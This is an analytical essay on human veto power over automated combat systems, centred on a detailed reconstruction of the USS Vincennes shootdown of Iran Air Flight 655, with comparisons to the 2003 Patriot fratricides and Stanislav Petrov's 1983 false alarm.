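# Operators with a veto over automated combat systems: the USS Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and Stanislav Petrov

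## What it means to hold a veto over a combat system

A veto over a combat system is a person's recognised right to stop an attack, or withhold an attack warning, when either is based on data from a machine. Radars and satellites detect objects that nobody can see with the naked eye, computers track and sometimes label them, and an officer or crew makes the final decision. Armed forces treat that decision as a safeguard. American rules, for instance, require "positive human control" of automated air and missile defences, but Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years in the field, complains in *Patriot Wars* that nobody has ever clearly defined the phrase.

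In three well-documented cases someone had the standing to say no to such a machine, or to the people reading it.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system built around a powerful radar. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was closing on him, and he turned the firing key. The missiles killed all of the some 290 people on the airliner, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

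Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and then a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. Before the second shootdown, it had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The crews had the power to stop both engagements but did not.

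Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the Oko satellite system signalled that American nuclear missiles were on their way. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that the system reported one launch, then more, and eventually five. Petrov reported the alarm as false. He was right, and neither side attacked.

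Aboard the Vincennes, the crew were wrong although their combat system's data were right. The Navy's investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on those data alone. In the Patriot and Oko cases, the system was wrong. The holder of a veto may therefore have to catch either a machine's mistake or a colleague's, and a check that helps with one can be useless for the other. A closer look at the screen might have corrected the Vincennes's crew, but it would mostly have shown the Patriot crews the same false label again.

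### Tracks and IFF

Operators aboard the Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one by radar, whatever its angle to the ship. Radar sends out a burst of radio waves and detects the echo, which gives the direction and distance of whatever the waves struck. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), a report to the US Congress, explains that a typical burst lasts about a millionth of a second. In that time radio waves travel some 300 metres, several times the length of any airliner, so the echoes from the nose and tail merge and the aircraft appears as a blob.

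A computer joins successive radar echoes into a track, which is a numbered, continuing record of one object's position, speed and height. Flight 655 was track 4131. Much of a track's usefulness comes from its history. If a surveillance radar has followed an aircraft since it left an enemy airfield, few people would dispute that it is an enemy aircraft. But a radar can lose a track when the aircraft flies behind a mountain or too close to another aircraft, and when a clear echo returns, nobody can tell from the radar alone which airfield it came from.

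Since the blob has no markings, air forces use IFF, short for identification friend or foe, a coded radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The query is a pair of pulses, and the gap between them determines its type. A gap of three microseconds means Mode 1, five means Mode 2 and eight means Mode 3. The transponder replies on a slightly different frequency with a string of twelve time slots, each of which holds a pulse or stays empty, allowing 2¹² = 4,096 different replies. The antenna that sends the query points the same way as the radar beam, so the crew can match a reply to a blob.

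Modes 1 and 2 are military. Mode 3 is shared with civil aviation, which adopted it in the 1950s as Mode A, and air traffic controllers use it to tell one airliner from another. Mode C, another civil query, makes the transponder report the aircraft's altitude. Mode 4 is a military query, encrypted so that an enemy cannot locate friendly aircraft by triggering their transponders.

IFF can identify friends but not enemies, which is an important limitation for anyone deciding whether to shoot. *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), a companion chapter from the same office, points out that an aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a dead transponder. Some pilots in the Vietnam War deliberately switched theirs off when entering enemy airspace, for fear of giving themselves away. In the Persian Gulf, a reply in the airliners' mode did not prove that an aircraft was an airliner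 either, because American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft reply in Modes 1, 2 and 3 and sometimes fly along commercial routes.

A person or a machine has to classify the object, for example as an airliner, a fighter or a missile, using its track, its IFF replies and whatever else is known. When the evidence is inconclusive, the rules of engagement supply a default. During hostilities, the US Navy assumed that an aircraft approaching one of its carriers was hostile unless it could show otherwise, because a single attacker getting through could cripple the ship. Fighter pilots defending a wide area with several layers of other defences assumed that an aircraft was friendly unless shown to be hostile, because an intruder they let pass would still face those other defences, whereas shooting down a friendly aircraft could not be undone.

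### What the three machines did

Aegis tracks objects and displays data about them. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed its strengths when he endorsed the investigators' findings: a long-range radar, fast reactions, the ability to track many targets at once, and displays that combine radar data with other inputs. He added that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this still required human judgment. When an operator selected a track, the console showed its number, course, speed, altitude, range and IFF replies, along with an identity label, which came from the crew on 3 July 1988.

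Patriot automates more of the chain. It classifies objects by itself, and in automatic mode it also fires unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises it. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone had authorised Safeguard to fire, the computer ran the battle. That was reasonable for the opening salvo of a nuclear war, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where misclassification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode.

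Ballistic missiles changed this, because intercepting one is too fast and intricate for a person to take part in step by step. Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came out of the war with great confidence in it. In Hawley's view, the mode's weakness is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can steer what the computer is doing.

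Oko had no weapons. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which left the leadership perhaps 15 minutes to respond. Satellites that detected the launch itself might extend this to 30. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes satellites on long elliptical orbits with infrared and visible-light sensors that could detect a burning missile motor against space but not against the Earth's surface. They sent their images in real time to a control station about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow. The system began limited work in 1978 and went on combat duty in 1982, still troubled by faulty spacecraft and software. The military mainly needed its warning network to detect an attack large enough to endanger Soviet retaliation, and did not need it to detect every launch. Petrov's centre was responsible for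 validating the satellites' warnings before they went to the main early-warning command centre.

### Withholding consent and interrupting

Hawley's report divides the Patriot decision cycle into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. The radar detects and classifies an object, and people add what they know from other sources. They then ask whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement make it a valid target. The two modes differ at the third stage, because one fires only if the operator approves and the other fires unless the operator stops it. At the fourth stage the missile is in the air, but the operator can still abort it.

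Specialists describe the first arrangement as having a human "in the loop" and the second as having one "on the loop". The difference is clearest when the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are undecided, distracted by another target, or talking on the wrong radio channel. Inaction counts as refusal in semi-automatic mode, so the weapon does not fire, but it counts as approval in automatic mode, even though everyone has the same rights and the same opinion of the target in both cases.

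The effect of delay depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, an operator who waits another thirty seconds withholds fire for that time and can still consent afterwards. If the threat is real, though, it will be closer by then, and the right decision may come too late to help. In automatic mode, the same wait leaves the operator thirty seconds less to intervene. Once the computer has fired, the operator can only abort, and only while the missile is in flight. An abort is an interrupting veto even when someone consented to the launch. It is hard to use well because the person who would have to abort has often just agreed to fire, and needs a new reason to reconsider within seconds.

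Whoever chooses the mode decides in advance who bears the risk when an aircraft's identity is in doubt. Semi-automatic mode protects the misidentified aircraft, at some risk to the people the battery defends, and automatic mode does the reverse. I would not rank one above the other in general.

 Against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, as Hawley concedes, operators who insist on approving every shot could be overwhelmed.

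The Vincennes fits the first arrangement because no missile left the ship until people had authorised it. Petrov fits neither arrangement because he controlled no weapon. He could only withhold his endorsement of a warning, and the effect of his silence would have depended on officers above him.

### Formal, hollow and effective vetoes

A formal veto is the recognised right to stop or withhold an action, regardless of what the holder knows or can do in practice. Rogers and the Patriot crews clearly had one. Whether it was useful is a separate question, and the natural test is to ask whether the outcome would have differed without the person who held it.

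The test should compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if the machine, data and recommendation were the same but the operator had no right to refuse, so the recommended action went ahead. A formal veto is hollow if the outcomes would be the same in both cases. Removing the operator altogether would be less useful, because a Patriot in semi-automatic mode never fires without one, so everyone who ever authorised a shot would count as having changed the outcome, including those who would have authorised anything. Hawley has seen officials treat little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station" as enough to satisfy the demand for human control. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

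A veto is effective if the person holding it would probably stop a wrong action and let a right one proceed. *Avoiding Fratricide* describes an attack as a chain running from detection through classification and decision to the shot, and a correction at any link can prevent an error. To make that correction, the shooter must receive accurate information about the target. A person without such information may still refuse to fire and turn out to be right, but the refusal is lucky, because the person would also have refused if the threat had been real.

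Always refusing fails for a related reason. It changes outcomes a great deal, so it is not hollow, but it blocks right attacks as well as wrong ones. Commanders came close to this in the 1991 Gulf War, when they kept Patriot on a permanent hold against aircraft. Friendly aircraft strayed into the Army's air defence zones many times, and no ground-based missile hit any of them. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* records that Patriot also played essentially no part in defending against aircraft.

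Suppose a coastal battery's radar recommends attacking twenty objects in a season, of which sixteen are enemy drones and four are friendly rescue helicopters. Four officers face the same twenty recommendations in semi-automatic mode. Arne approves them all, Berit refuses them all, and Carl tosses a coin. Dora telephones the coastguard, which knows where its helicopters are.

| Officer | Drones shot down (of 16) | Helicopters spared (of 4) | Kind of veto |
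|---|---|---|---|
| Arne | 16 | 0 | Hollow |
| Berit | 0 | 4 | Constant refusal |
| Carl | about 8 | about 2 | Luck |
| Dora | 15 | 3 | Effective |

Suppose that one night the object is a helicopter, Carl's coin comes up for refusal and Dora's call goes through. Berit, Carl and Dora all hold fire, and the log records three identical good decisions, although only Dora's depended on the object being a helicopter. A single outcome, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about the operator's veto. Dora loses a helicopter once in the season, but that doesn't make her veto hollow.

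If her telephone line is cut, she keeps her rank, her training and her right to refuse, but she loses independent evidence, meaning information about the target whose errors do not share a cause with the machine's errors. With only the radar's label to go on, she can behave like Arne or like Berit, or guess. Even with a working line, she may run out of time. If the battery is in automatic mode, with twenty seconds between the recommendation and the shot, and the call to the coastguard takes forty, the battery will shoot down the helicopter before she gets an answer.

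## What the Vincennes captain was told

During the engagement, Aegis recorded on tape the aircraft it was tracking, the IFF replies it received and most of the buttons its operators pressed. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony and with recordings of the radio channels. The comparison covers the 7 minutes and 8 seconds from the first radar detection of the airliner to the first missile's impact. In that time the crew told Rogers that the aircraft was answering IFF queries in a military mode and descending towards him. Both reports were wrong, and neither appears in the Aegis data.

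The tapes do not cover the consoles of Rogers, his air-warfare adviser or the officer directing the surface battle, so the investigators had only testimony about what those three had on their displays.

### The seven minutes

The Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, opened fire on the Iranian gunboats at 06:43 GMT. Flight 655 took off four minutes later. Rogers was in the combat information centre, a darkened room of consoles and large screens, and was paying attention mostly to the boats. He relied on his air-warfare adviser, who sat to his left, for news of the air. The adviser listened to more junior operators. The identification supervisor handled IFF, and the tactical information coordinator announced developments over a shared voice circuit. The circuit was meant for a handful of coordinators, but so many other stations had joined it that people struggled to get a message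 across.

At 06:50 a round jammed in the forward gun, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

The table sets the Aegis data beside what people were saying at the time. Distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Time (GMT) | Distance | What Aegis recorded | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet, Mode 3 code 6760 | "Unknown, assumed enemy"; talk of an F-14 |
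| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, Mode 3 code 6760 | Mode 2 code 1100, possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | An F-14, in a report to Bahrain; "possible COMAIR" from one officer |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet | A request to fire, which Rogers refused |
| 06:53 | 16 to 14 | 11,230 feet, rising to 12,000 | Correct altitudes at first, then a descent |
| 06:54:05 | About 11.5 | Above 12,000 feet, still climbing | Descending and speeding up; Rogers turned the key |
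| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The crew suspected the aircraft when all they knew about it was where it came from. Under a standing order, every track from Iran counted as "unknown, assumed enemy", and an operator applied that label as the airliner crossed the coast. Bandar Abbas served fighters as well as airliners, and Iran had moved at least one F-14 there eight days earlier. Several people in the room believed that the ship's signals-intelligence station had just announced an F-14, but the operator at that station denied it.

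The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable at his console to see whether the aircraft could be a scheduled flight. He did not find Flight 655, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office. The schedule that the Navy had sent its ships five days before listed the flight for Tuesdays and Sundays, and 3 July was a Sunday. The flight was due to leave at 09:50 local time but left at 10:17. Cox blames the failed search on this delay, the dark room and a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

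### The military code

Aegis queried each aircraft once a minute and stored the reply with that aircraft's track. The only identity code it received from Flight 655 was 6760 in Mode 3, which the Bandar Abbas control tower had given the pilot before take-off. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft that could reply in Mode 2.

The identification supervisor also had a separate indicator, which displayed IFF replies without matching them to tracks. It accepted replies only from a chosen distance, set by a range gate. When he selected Flight 655 just after take-off, he placed the gate over Bandar Abbas, where the aircraft then was. He had to move the gate by hand to follow the aircraft, but he left it in place for almost 90 seconds with the track still selected, while the airliner flew several miles out to sea. Anything the indicator displayed in that time came from near the airfield.

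A display on the Vincennes showed a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent it, perhaps an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport. The curve of the earth would normally have blocked the signal from a transponder on the ground to a ship more than 40 miles away. But that morning, layers of air just above the sea were bending radio waves along the surface, an effect engineers call ducting, and signals were travelling much farther than usual.

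American intelligence had linked code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. At about 06:50 the supervisor announced the code on the shared circuit as a possible F-14, and another operator attached the label "F-14" to the track on the large screens. By then the airliner was about 13 miles closer to the ship than when the radar first detected it. Two other operators later remembered seeing 1100. One remembered it on his console's main read-out, but according to the tapes it never appeared there.

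A single military reply, in Mode 2, had been enough to make the crew think they were facing a fighter. The tactical information coordinator sensibly queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode 3 reply, which civilian aircraft also give. That was a reason to doubt the Mode 2 reply, but no number of Mode 3 replies could have cleared the aircraft, because Iranian military aircraft used Mode 3 too.

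### Approval from Bahrain

At 06:51, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the air-warfare adviser radioed the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less. The adviser reported an Iranian F-14, said the crew of the Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away, and asked whether Less agreed. Less did, but told them to warn the aircraft first.

Less was aboard his flagship, USS Coronado, which was tied up at a pier in Bahrain. The data link that should have given him the ships' radar tracks was not working, so he relied on the radio. He later gave three reasons for agreeing: the Vincennes had identified an F-14, the aircraft was approaching the ship, and he had told the ship to warn it. The first two came from the ship's own request for permission. The flagship had airline timetables, but they were in the operations office, not in the room where Less and his staff were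 following the battle.

Less had a formal veto, but it was of little use on this occasion because he had no independent evidence. A reply from the wrong place had been reported on the ship's internal circuit as a possible F-14, and the word "possible" was gone by the time the report reached Bahrain. His one condition changed little, because the Vincennes had begun warning the aircraft two minutes earlier. He could still have refused, for instance by insisting that somebody see the aircraft before anyone fired at it, but he would then have refused permission to fire at a real F-14 as well. The rules of engagement did not even require Rogers to consult him when time was short, since commanders on the scene could declare an aircraft hostile themselves.

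### Holding fire at 20 miles

At about the time of the call to Bahrain, an officer in the combat information centre noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing, at around 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", Navy shorthand for a commercial airliner, to Rogers and the air-warfare adviser. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else took up the suggestion. The climb was the best available evidence that the aircraft was not attacking, but the officer's recorded words give only his conclusion. If he had said that the aircraft was climbing, Rogers could have had somebody check this in a second or two.

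Rogers still had doubts. At 06:52 the aircraft reached 20 miles, the distance at which he had planned to shoot. The officer he trusted most on air warfare asked to fire, and Rogers vetoed it because the ship's receivers had not picked up any radar emissions from the aircraft. The receivers had played no part in the IFF mistake, so this evidence was independent of it, but it was also ambiguous. An F-14 could attack with its radar off, and the airliner's weather radar, if it was on, had a narrow beam that pointed upwards with the climbing aircraft and was hard to detect.

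The unanswered warnings were ambiguous too. The Vincennes sent some of them on a military distress channel, where the task force had told arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer. It sent others on the international distress channel, which the airliner's pilot could have received, but he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control and probably wasn't listening. The warnings gave a course and speed but did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. When the Vincennes challenged an Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft at 06:48, the P-3 replied that it was on a search mission and would keep away.

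When Rogers held fire, he also let the crew illuminate the aircraft with a fire-control radar, whose beam guides the missile to its target. The beam can also help show whether an aircraft is a fighter, because a fighter carries a receiver that alerts the pilot, who may then turn away. An airliner normally has no such receiver and flies on. The air-warfare adviser testified that after Rogers gave this order the aircraft appeared to veer towards the Montgomery, which the adviser counted as a hostile sign.

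The tapes give good reason to doubt that the beam was ever on before Rogers turned the key. The missile supervisor pressed the button requesting it more than 20 times, and the system rejected each request because the officer coordinating the ship's own air defence had not completed the authorisation. That officer, who had not finished qualifying for his post, responded to the console message "select weapon" five times by pressing "engage" or "assign" instead of the required "standard missile" button. If no beam was on, the aircraft cannot have been reacting to one. The aircraft also did not veer, as its recorded heading stayed within about a degree of 210 from 06:52 until the impact.

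Rogers gained a little over a minute by waiting, but he could not wait much longer. The aircraft was covering more than six miles a minute. American intelligence believed Iranian aircraft had missiles that could reach 13 miles, and Rogers's own missiles became less effective inside 10. An Iraqi aircraft had hit USS Stark in the same waters the year before. The extra time would help only if he received better information, but instead he was told that the aircraft was descending.

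### The climb and the reported descent

The four large screens in the combat information centre displayed a flat map. They could show an aircraft's label, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only in the text read-out of a console whose operator had selected the aircraft's track, and Rogers had selected the gunboats. He did not normally use the read-out anyway, because he thought his operators were better trained to interpret it. The large screens therefore showed the false label "F-14" without the altitude that would have cast doubt on it.

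The map was also misleading in a smaller way, because the adviser's screen showed the airway from Bandar Abbas to Dubai as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the centreline, well inside the corridor. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the centreline, and he took the distance as evidence that this aircraft was not one.

Yet members of his crew were reading out correct altitudes. The operators who warned the aircraft by radio usually included its course, speed and height. They gave 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 at 06:51, and 9,000 and then 10,000 at 06:52, all close to the altitudes on the tapes. Anyone following the warnings could have worked out that the aircraft was climbing, but the operators were addressing the pilot, and Rogers was getting his information from his adviser and the internal circuit.

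Fogarty found that the altitudes on that circuit were also right until 06:53:45, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. By then the tactical information coordinator was using every gap on the circuit to give updates, because he feared that his superiors were forgetting the aircraft. He began to report that it was losing height. A read-out in front of the adviser would have contradicted this, but he did not look at it before passing the report to Rogers, who turned the key at 06:54:05.

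The reviewers estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of descent and the decision to fire. The coordinator's memory does not fit this estimate well. He recalled no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles, and the aircraft was still more than 11 miles away when Rogers turned the key, so by his account the first false report came at almost the same moment as the decision. Other testimony suggests an earlier report. The adviser remembered continually hearing that the aircraft was descending, Rogers gave the descent as one of his reasons for firing, and another operator said he had announced it between 25 and 20 miles, on a different circuit and without a track number. Rogers probably heard of a descent before he fired, though perhaps only just before.

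Nobody has established where the error came from. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator either misread his display and swapped altitude and range, or called out only the range and his listeners took the falling numbers for altitude.

Another explanation is that a track number was reused. The Vincennes had at first numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS Sides was tracking it as 4131. At 06:48 the Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks and switched to 4131. Three minutes later the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 on the shared data link for an American strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. According to Cox, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the American aircraft, which was on its way down to its carrier.

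Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But somebody may still have asked for the old number, which is all that the explanation in Cox requires. The tapes give this some support. At 06:52 an operator briefly selected the aircraft numbered 4474, which was then flying at 448 knots, and the crew's report after the shootdown put the airliner's speed at 445 knots, about 60 more than the radar had measured. But Aegis dropped 4474 some 40 seconds later, before the coordinator's last reports, so a confusion of numbers could more easily explain an early report of descent than the final ones. Nobody can test the idea properly without data from Rogers's console or his adviser's.

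The crew's memories do not settle the question either. Several crew members were sure that the aircraft was at about 7,800 feet when they fired. Fogarty traced one such memory to a genuine reading of 7,800 feet, but it came 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the airliner fell towards the sea.

### From the key to the launch

Rogers later listed sixteen considerations behind his decision, many of them true. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and the aircraft was heading for his ship and not answering. All of this would have been just as true with an airliner on that route that morning. The reports that would have distinguished a fighter from an airliner, the Mode 2 code and the descent, were false, so Rogers could weigh everything he had heard carefully and still reach the wrong answer.

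After the key was turned, operators still had to press buttons to launch the missiles. Three seconds after the key turn, the air-defence coordinator finally pressed "standard missile", so his earlier mistakes had caused very little delay. The missile supervisor asked him to confirm the order aloud, got the confirmation, and pressed "firing authorize" at 06:54:19. The first missile left the ship three seconds later, and the other followed one second after that. A radio operator was about to send another warning when he heard them launch.

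Two people besides Rogers had to act before the ship could fire a missile, but the procedure did not call on either man to check what the target was. The supervisor was confirming that he had an order to shoot, and he had one.

### What USS Sides saw

USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and had followed Flight 655 since 06:48. Its crew heard the Vincennes report an F-14, but they had their own radar and IFF equipment. One operator read a civilian code and an altitude of 7,000 feet, and concluded that this was the "Haj flight", the American crews' nickname for the regular Iran Air service. A colleague remembered that the two of them had told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement in the room, with people yelling about a commercial airliner.

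The captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, also judged that the aircraft was harmless, but for different reasons. He told the investigators that it would not pass close to his ship, that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, that it was emitting no radar signals, and that there was precedent for such flights. All four reasons could also have applied to a fighter. Carlson noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the Iranian P-3. Cox goes further and writes that Carlson thought the aircraft was an airliner. In his account, the Sides had pointed its missile radar at the aircraft and got no reaction, a test the Vincennes probably never managed to carry out.

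Carlson's task was easier than Rogers's. The aircraft was flying across the front of the Sides rather than toward it, and nobody was shooting at his ship. If Carlson was wrong, the Vincennes or the Montgomery was more likely to suffer than the Sides. His calm is therefore a poor standard for judging Rogers. It is fairer to compare the two ships' operators, because both groups could read the aircraft's code and altitude, and those on the Sides drew the right conclusion.

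That conclusion was the independent evidence Rogers lacked, and he could have asked for it. The Sides had come under his tactical command at 06:51, and the two ships could talk by radio. Cox writes that Carlson did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. At 06:53 the Sides warned the aircraft on the international distress channel, describing it by its position and its civilian code, 6760. The operator responsible for that channel aboard the Vincennes heard another ship's challenge while he was preparing his own warning, and Rogers turned the key less than a minute later.

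## Whose judgment failed aboard the Vincennes

In a popular version of the story, the crew of the Vincennes trusted their computer too much. The political scientist P. W. Singer tells it this way in Brookings' *In the Loop*. He writes that Aegis displayed the airliner with an icon that made it look like an F-14, and that the crew believed the computer although the hard data pointed to a civilian aircraft. He adds that the command crew numbered 18 and that not one of them would question the computer.

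Suspicion of the computer began in the first weeks after the shootdown. According to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, senior naval officers had feared that Aegis would be found at fault, until leaked parts of Fogarty's findings blamed the operators.

Crew members attached both "unknown, assumed enemy" and "F-14" to the track, so Singer has this backwards. Aegis could classify aircraft as hostile automatically, but the only such rule legible in the published report covered unidentified aircraft above 55,000 feet, flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Flight 655 was at 13,500 feet, flying at about 380 knots, when the missile hit it. Aegis could also alert the crew to approaching aircraft, but Fogarty found that nothing triggered an alert during the engagement.

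One officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers refused the first request to fire. Rogers relied most on his air-warfare adviser, whose account of his own thinking is nearly the opposite of Singer's. The adviser told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning shipmates he had found reliable.

Singer's claim that Aegis was built to fight Soviet bombers over the open Atlantic is better supported. Fogarty also thought that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often reach further and react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. In a working paper on the shootdown, Rochlin describes the Vincennes as a ship optimised to defend a fleet against air attack and sent to patrol confined waters.

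Deference to a screen may also have played a part. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and was the first to review Fogarty's findings, thought that once an operator had entered "F-14" into the system, the label became a "positive, authoritative identification". The large screens showed it beside a course and speed that the radar had measured accurately, with no sign that the label rested on one IFF reply from the wrong place.

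Fogarty thought that Aegis had performed excellently, and that Rogers might not have fired if its data had been his only source. This is uncertain because, without the crew's reports, which gave him two false reasons for firing, Rogers would still have had an aircraft heading for his ship and ignoring warnings. It would also have been climbing along an airway and replying in a mode that airliners and Iranian fighters both used. Admiral Crowe, who reviewed the findings after Crist, pointed out that none of this proved it was not an F-14, and Aegis could not identify aircraft types.

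### Scenario fulfilment

The crew's memories differed so much from the tapes that Fogarty asked the Navy's Medical Corps for help. A psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived in Bahrain after the formal hearings had closed. They explained the differences as "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty and Crist both adopted this explanation. Once the tactical information coordinator heard about the Mode 2 reply, he was sure that an F-14 was attacking. An attacking aircraft might well descend, so he reported a descent while his console displayed a climb. Crist added that the coordinator was tired and under great tension, and was yelling by the end.

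The intelligence warnings and the task force's recent experience gave the crew reason to expect a fighter. In the month before the shootdown, the force's ships had challenged aircraft 150 times, 125 of them Iranian military aircraft and only two of them airliners. Yet many airliners flew in the region. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control area alone in one week that July. Someone who knew the region's air traffic only from the challenges could easily come to assume that an unidentified aircraft was military.

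Two details in the record weaken this explanation. One of the Vincennes's radio operators addressed the aircraft as an "Iranian fighter" at 06:51 and again at 06:52, so he had accepted the false identity, yet he read out its altitude correctly both times. Believing the aircraft was an F-14 was therefore not enough to make a person misread its altitude. The coordinator had believed it since about 06:50, but the altitudes on his circuit stayed correct for more than three minutes.

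Something else must have changed near the end. Rising stress may explain it, since the aircraft was getting close and the coordinator was trying to hold his superiors' attention. But a mix-up of range and altitude, which Fogarty also considered, would fit the same facts. Crowe noted that three other people had supported the report of a descent, and that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

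### Screens, seats and training

Crowe and Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci visited a mock-up of the Aegis displays at Wallops Island. Crowe came away thinking that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and that the large screens should show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He had also written that Aegis performed as designed, which is consistent with these criticisms because the hand-moved range gate and the large screens that didn't show altitude were part of the design.

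A better wall display that also showed the altitude probably would not have stopped the coordinator from misreporting it, because he already had the correct figure in front of him. But it would have given Rogers and everyone else in the room a chance to notice that he was wrong.

Rogers had also changed who oversaw air defence. On the way to the Gulf he decided that one of two senior officers would sit beside him as air-warfare adviser. That officer would oversee air defence for both the force and the ship, and would also report to Bahrain by radio on the air and surface fighting. The ship still had its own air-defence coordinator, but Fogarty found that he now acted largely as a console operator. The officer in that job on 3 July was also inexperienced. The tactical information coordinator thought him a weak leader and began to lead the air team himself.

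In Crist's view, this arrangement removed a double check. A stronger air-defence coordinator could have questioned the reports before they reached the adviser. The adviser could also have questioned them, but he had three jobs and trusted the people below him. Rogers practised "command by negation", under which subordinates carry on unless their commander overrules them, and this made him more dependent on what the adviser chose to tell him. Crist thought Rogers could not have foreseen the problem from earlier drills. Fogarty called the ship's battle doctrine sound, but he also recommended strengthening the coordinator's position and taking the radio away from the adviser, which suggests he saw the same weakness.

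The crew's drills had not tested whether they could tell an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter, as they had to on 3 July. During an exercise off the Philippines that May, 17 aircraft attacked the Vincennes, and the crew had to pick them out from other military and civilian traffic. They did so mainly with Mode 4, an encrypted military query that neither type of Iranian aircraft would have answered. The ship had also left home at short notice and missed two exercises designed for ships bound for the region. It had never been in combat. After the first leaks from the investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that experts were asking whether a year of training with Aegis, including simulated battles, could prepare sailors for the pressure of a real one.

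### The fight Rogers was already in

Rogers was focused on the gunboats because of decisions he had made in the preceding half hour. At 06:15 his helicopter crew reported that one group of boats had fired on them. The Vincennes headed north at high speed to meet the boats. At 06:39 the ship's crew asked permission to open fire, and Admiral Less first wanted confirmation that the boats were not leaving. The crew replied that the boats were closing and received permission two minutes later.

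Rogers testified that he had been ready to break off while the boats seemed to pose no further threat, but changed his mind when they turned towards his ships. He knew that such boats were most dangerous when they attacked together at speed, raking a ship with gunfire and rockets. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters, which the rules of engagement allowed in pursuit of an attacker that was still an imminent threat.

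Fogarty concluded that the crew had applied those rules correctly and that the surface action was effective. He did not consider, in any of his six opinions on it, whether the fight was worth having so close to an airfield that airliners used. That omission matters for judging the later decision, because the gun battle took up the captain's time, made the room tense, and gave him a reason to connect any aircraft from Bandar Abbas with the boats. Crowe thought Rogers had every right to make this connection until somebody disproved it. Even so, an officer can weaken his veto before he needs it by entering a situation that will leave him little time or attention to use it. If the Vincennes had stood off once the helicopter was safe, its crew would have had much less reason to fear Flight 655.

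Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the surface fight and then letting an airliner fly into it. The second charge has some support, since the control tower at Bandar Abbas had warned airliners about fighting in the past but gave Flight 655 no warning that morning.

### How much the false descent mattered

Crowe and Crist both thought that Rogers had acted properly given what he was told, but they disagreed about which information had led him to fire. Crist wrote that the adviser's last report, of an aircraft descending rapidly towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one report would have settled the matter either way.

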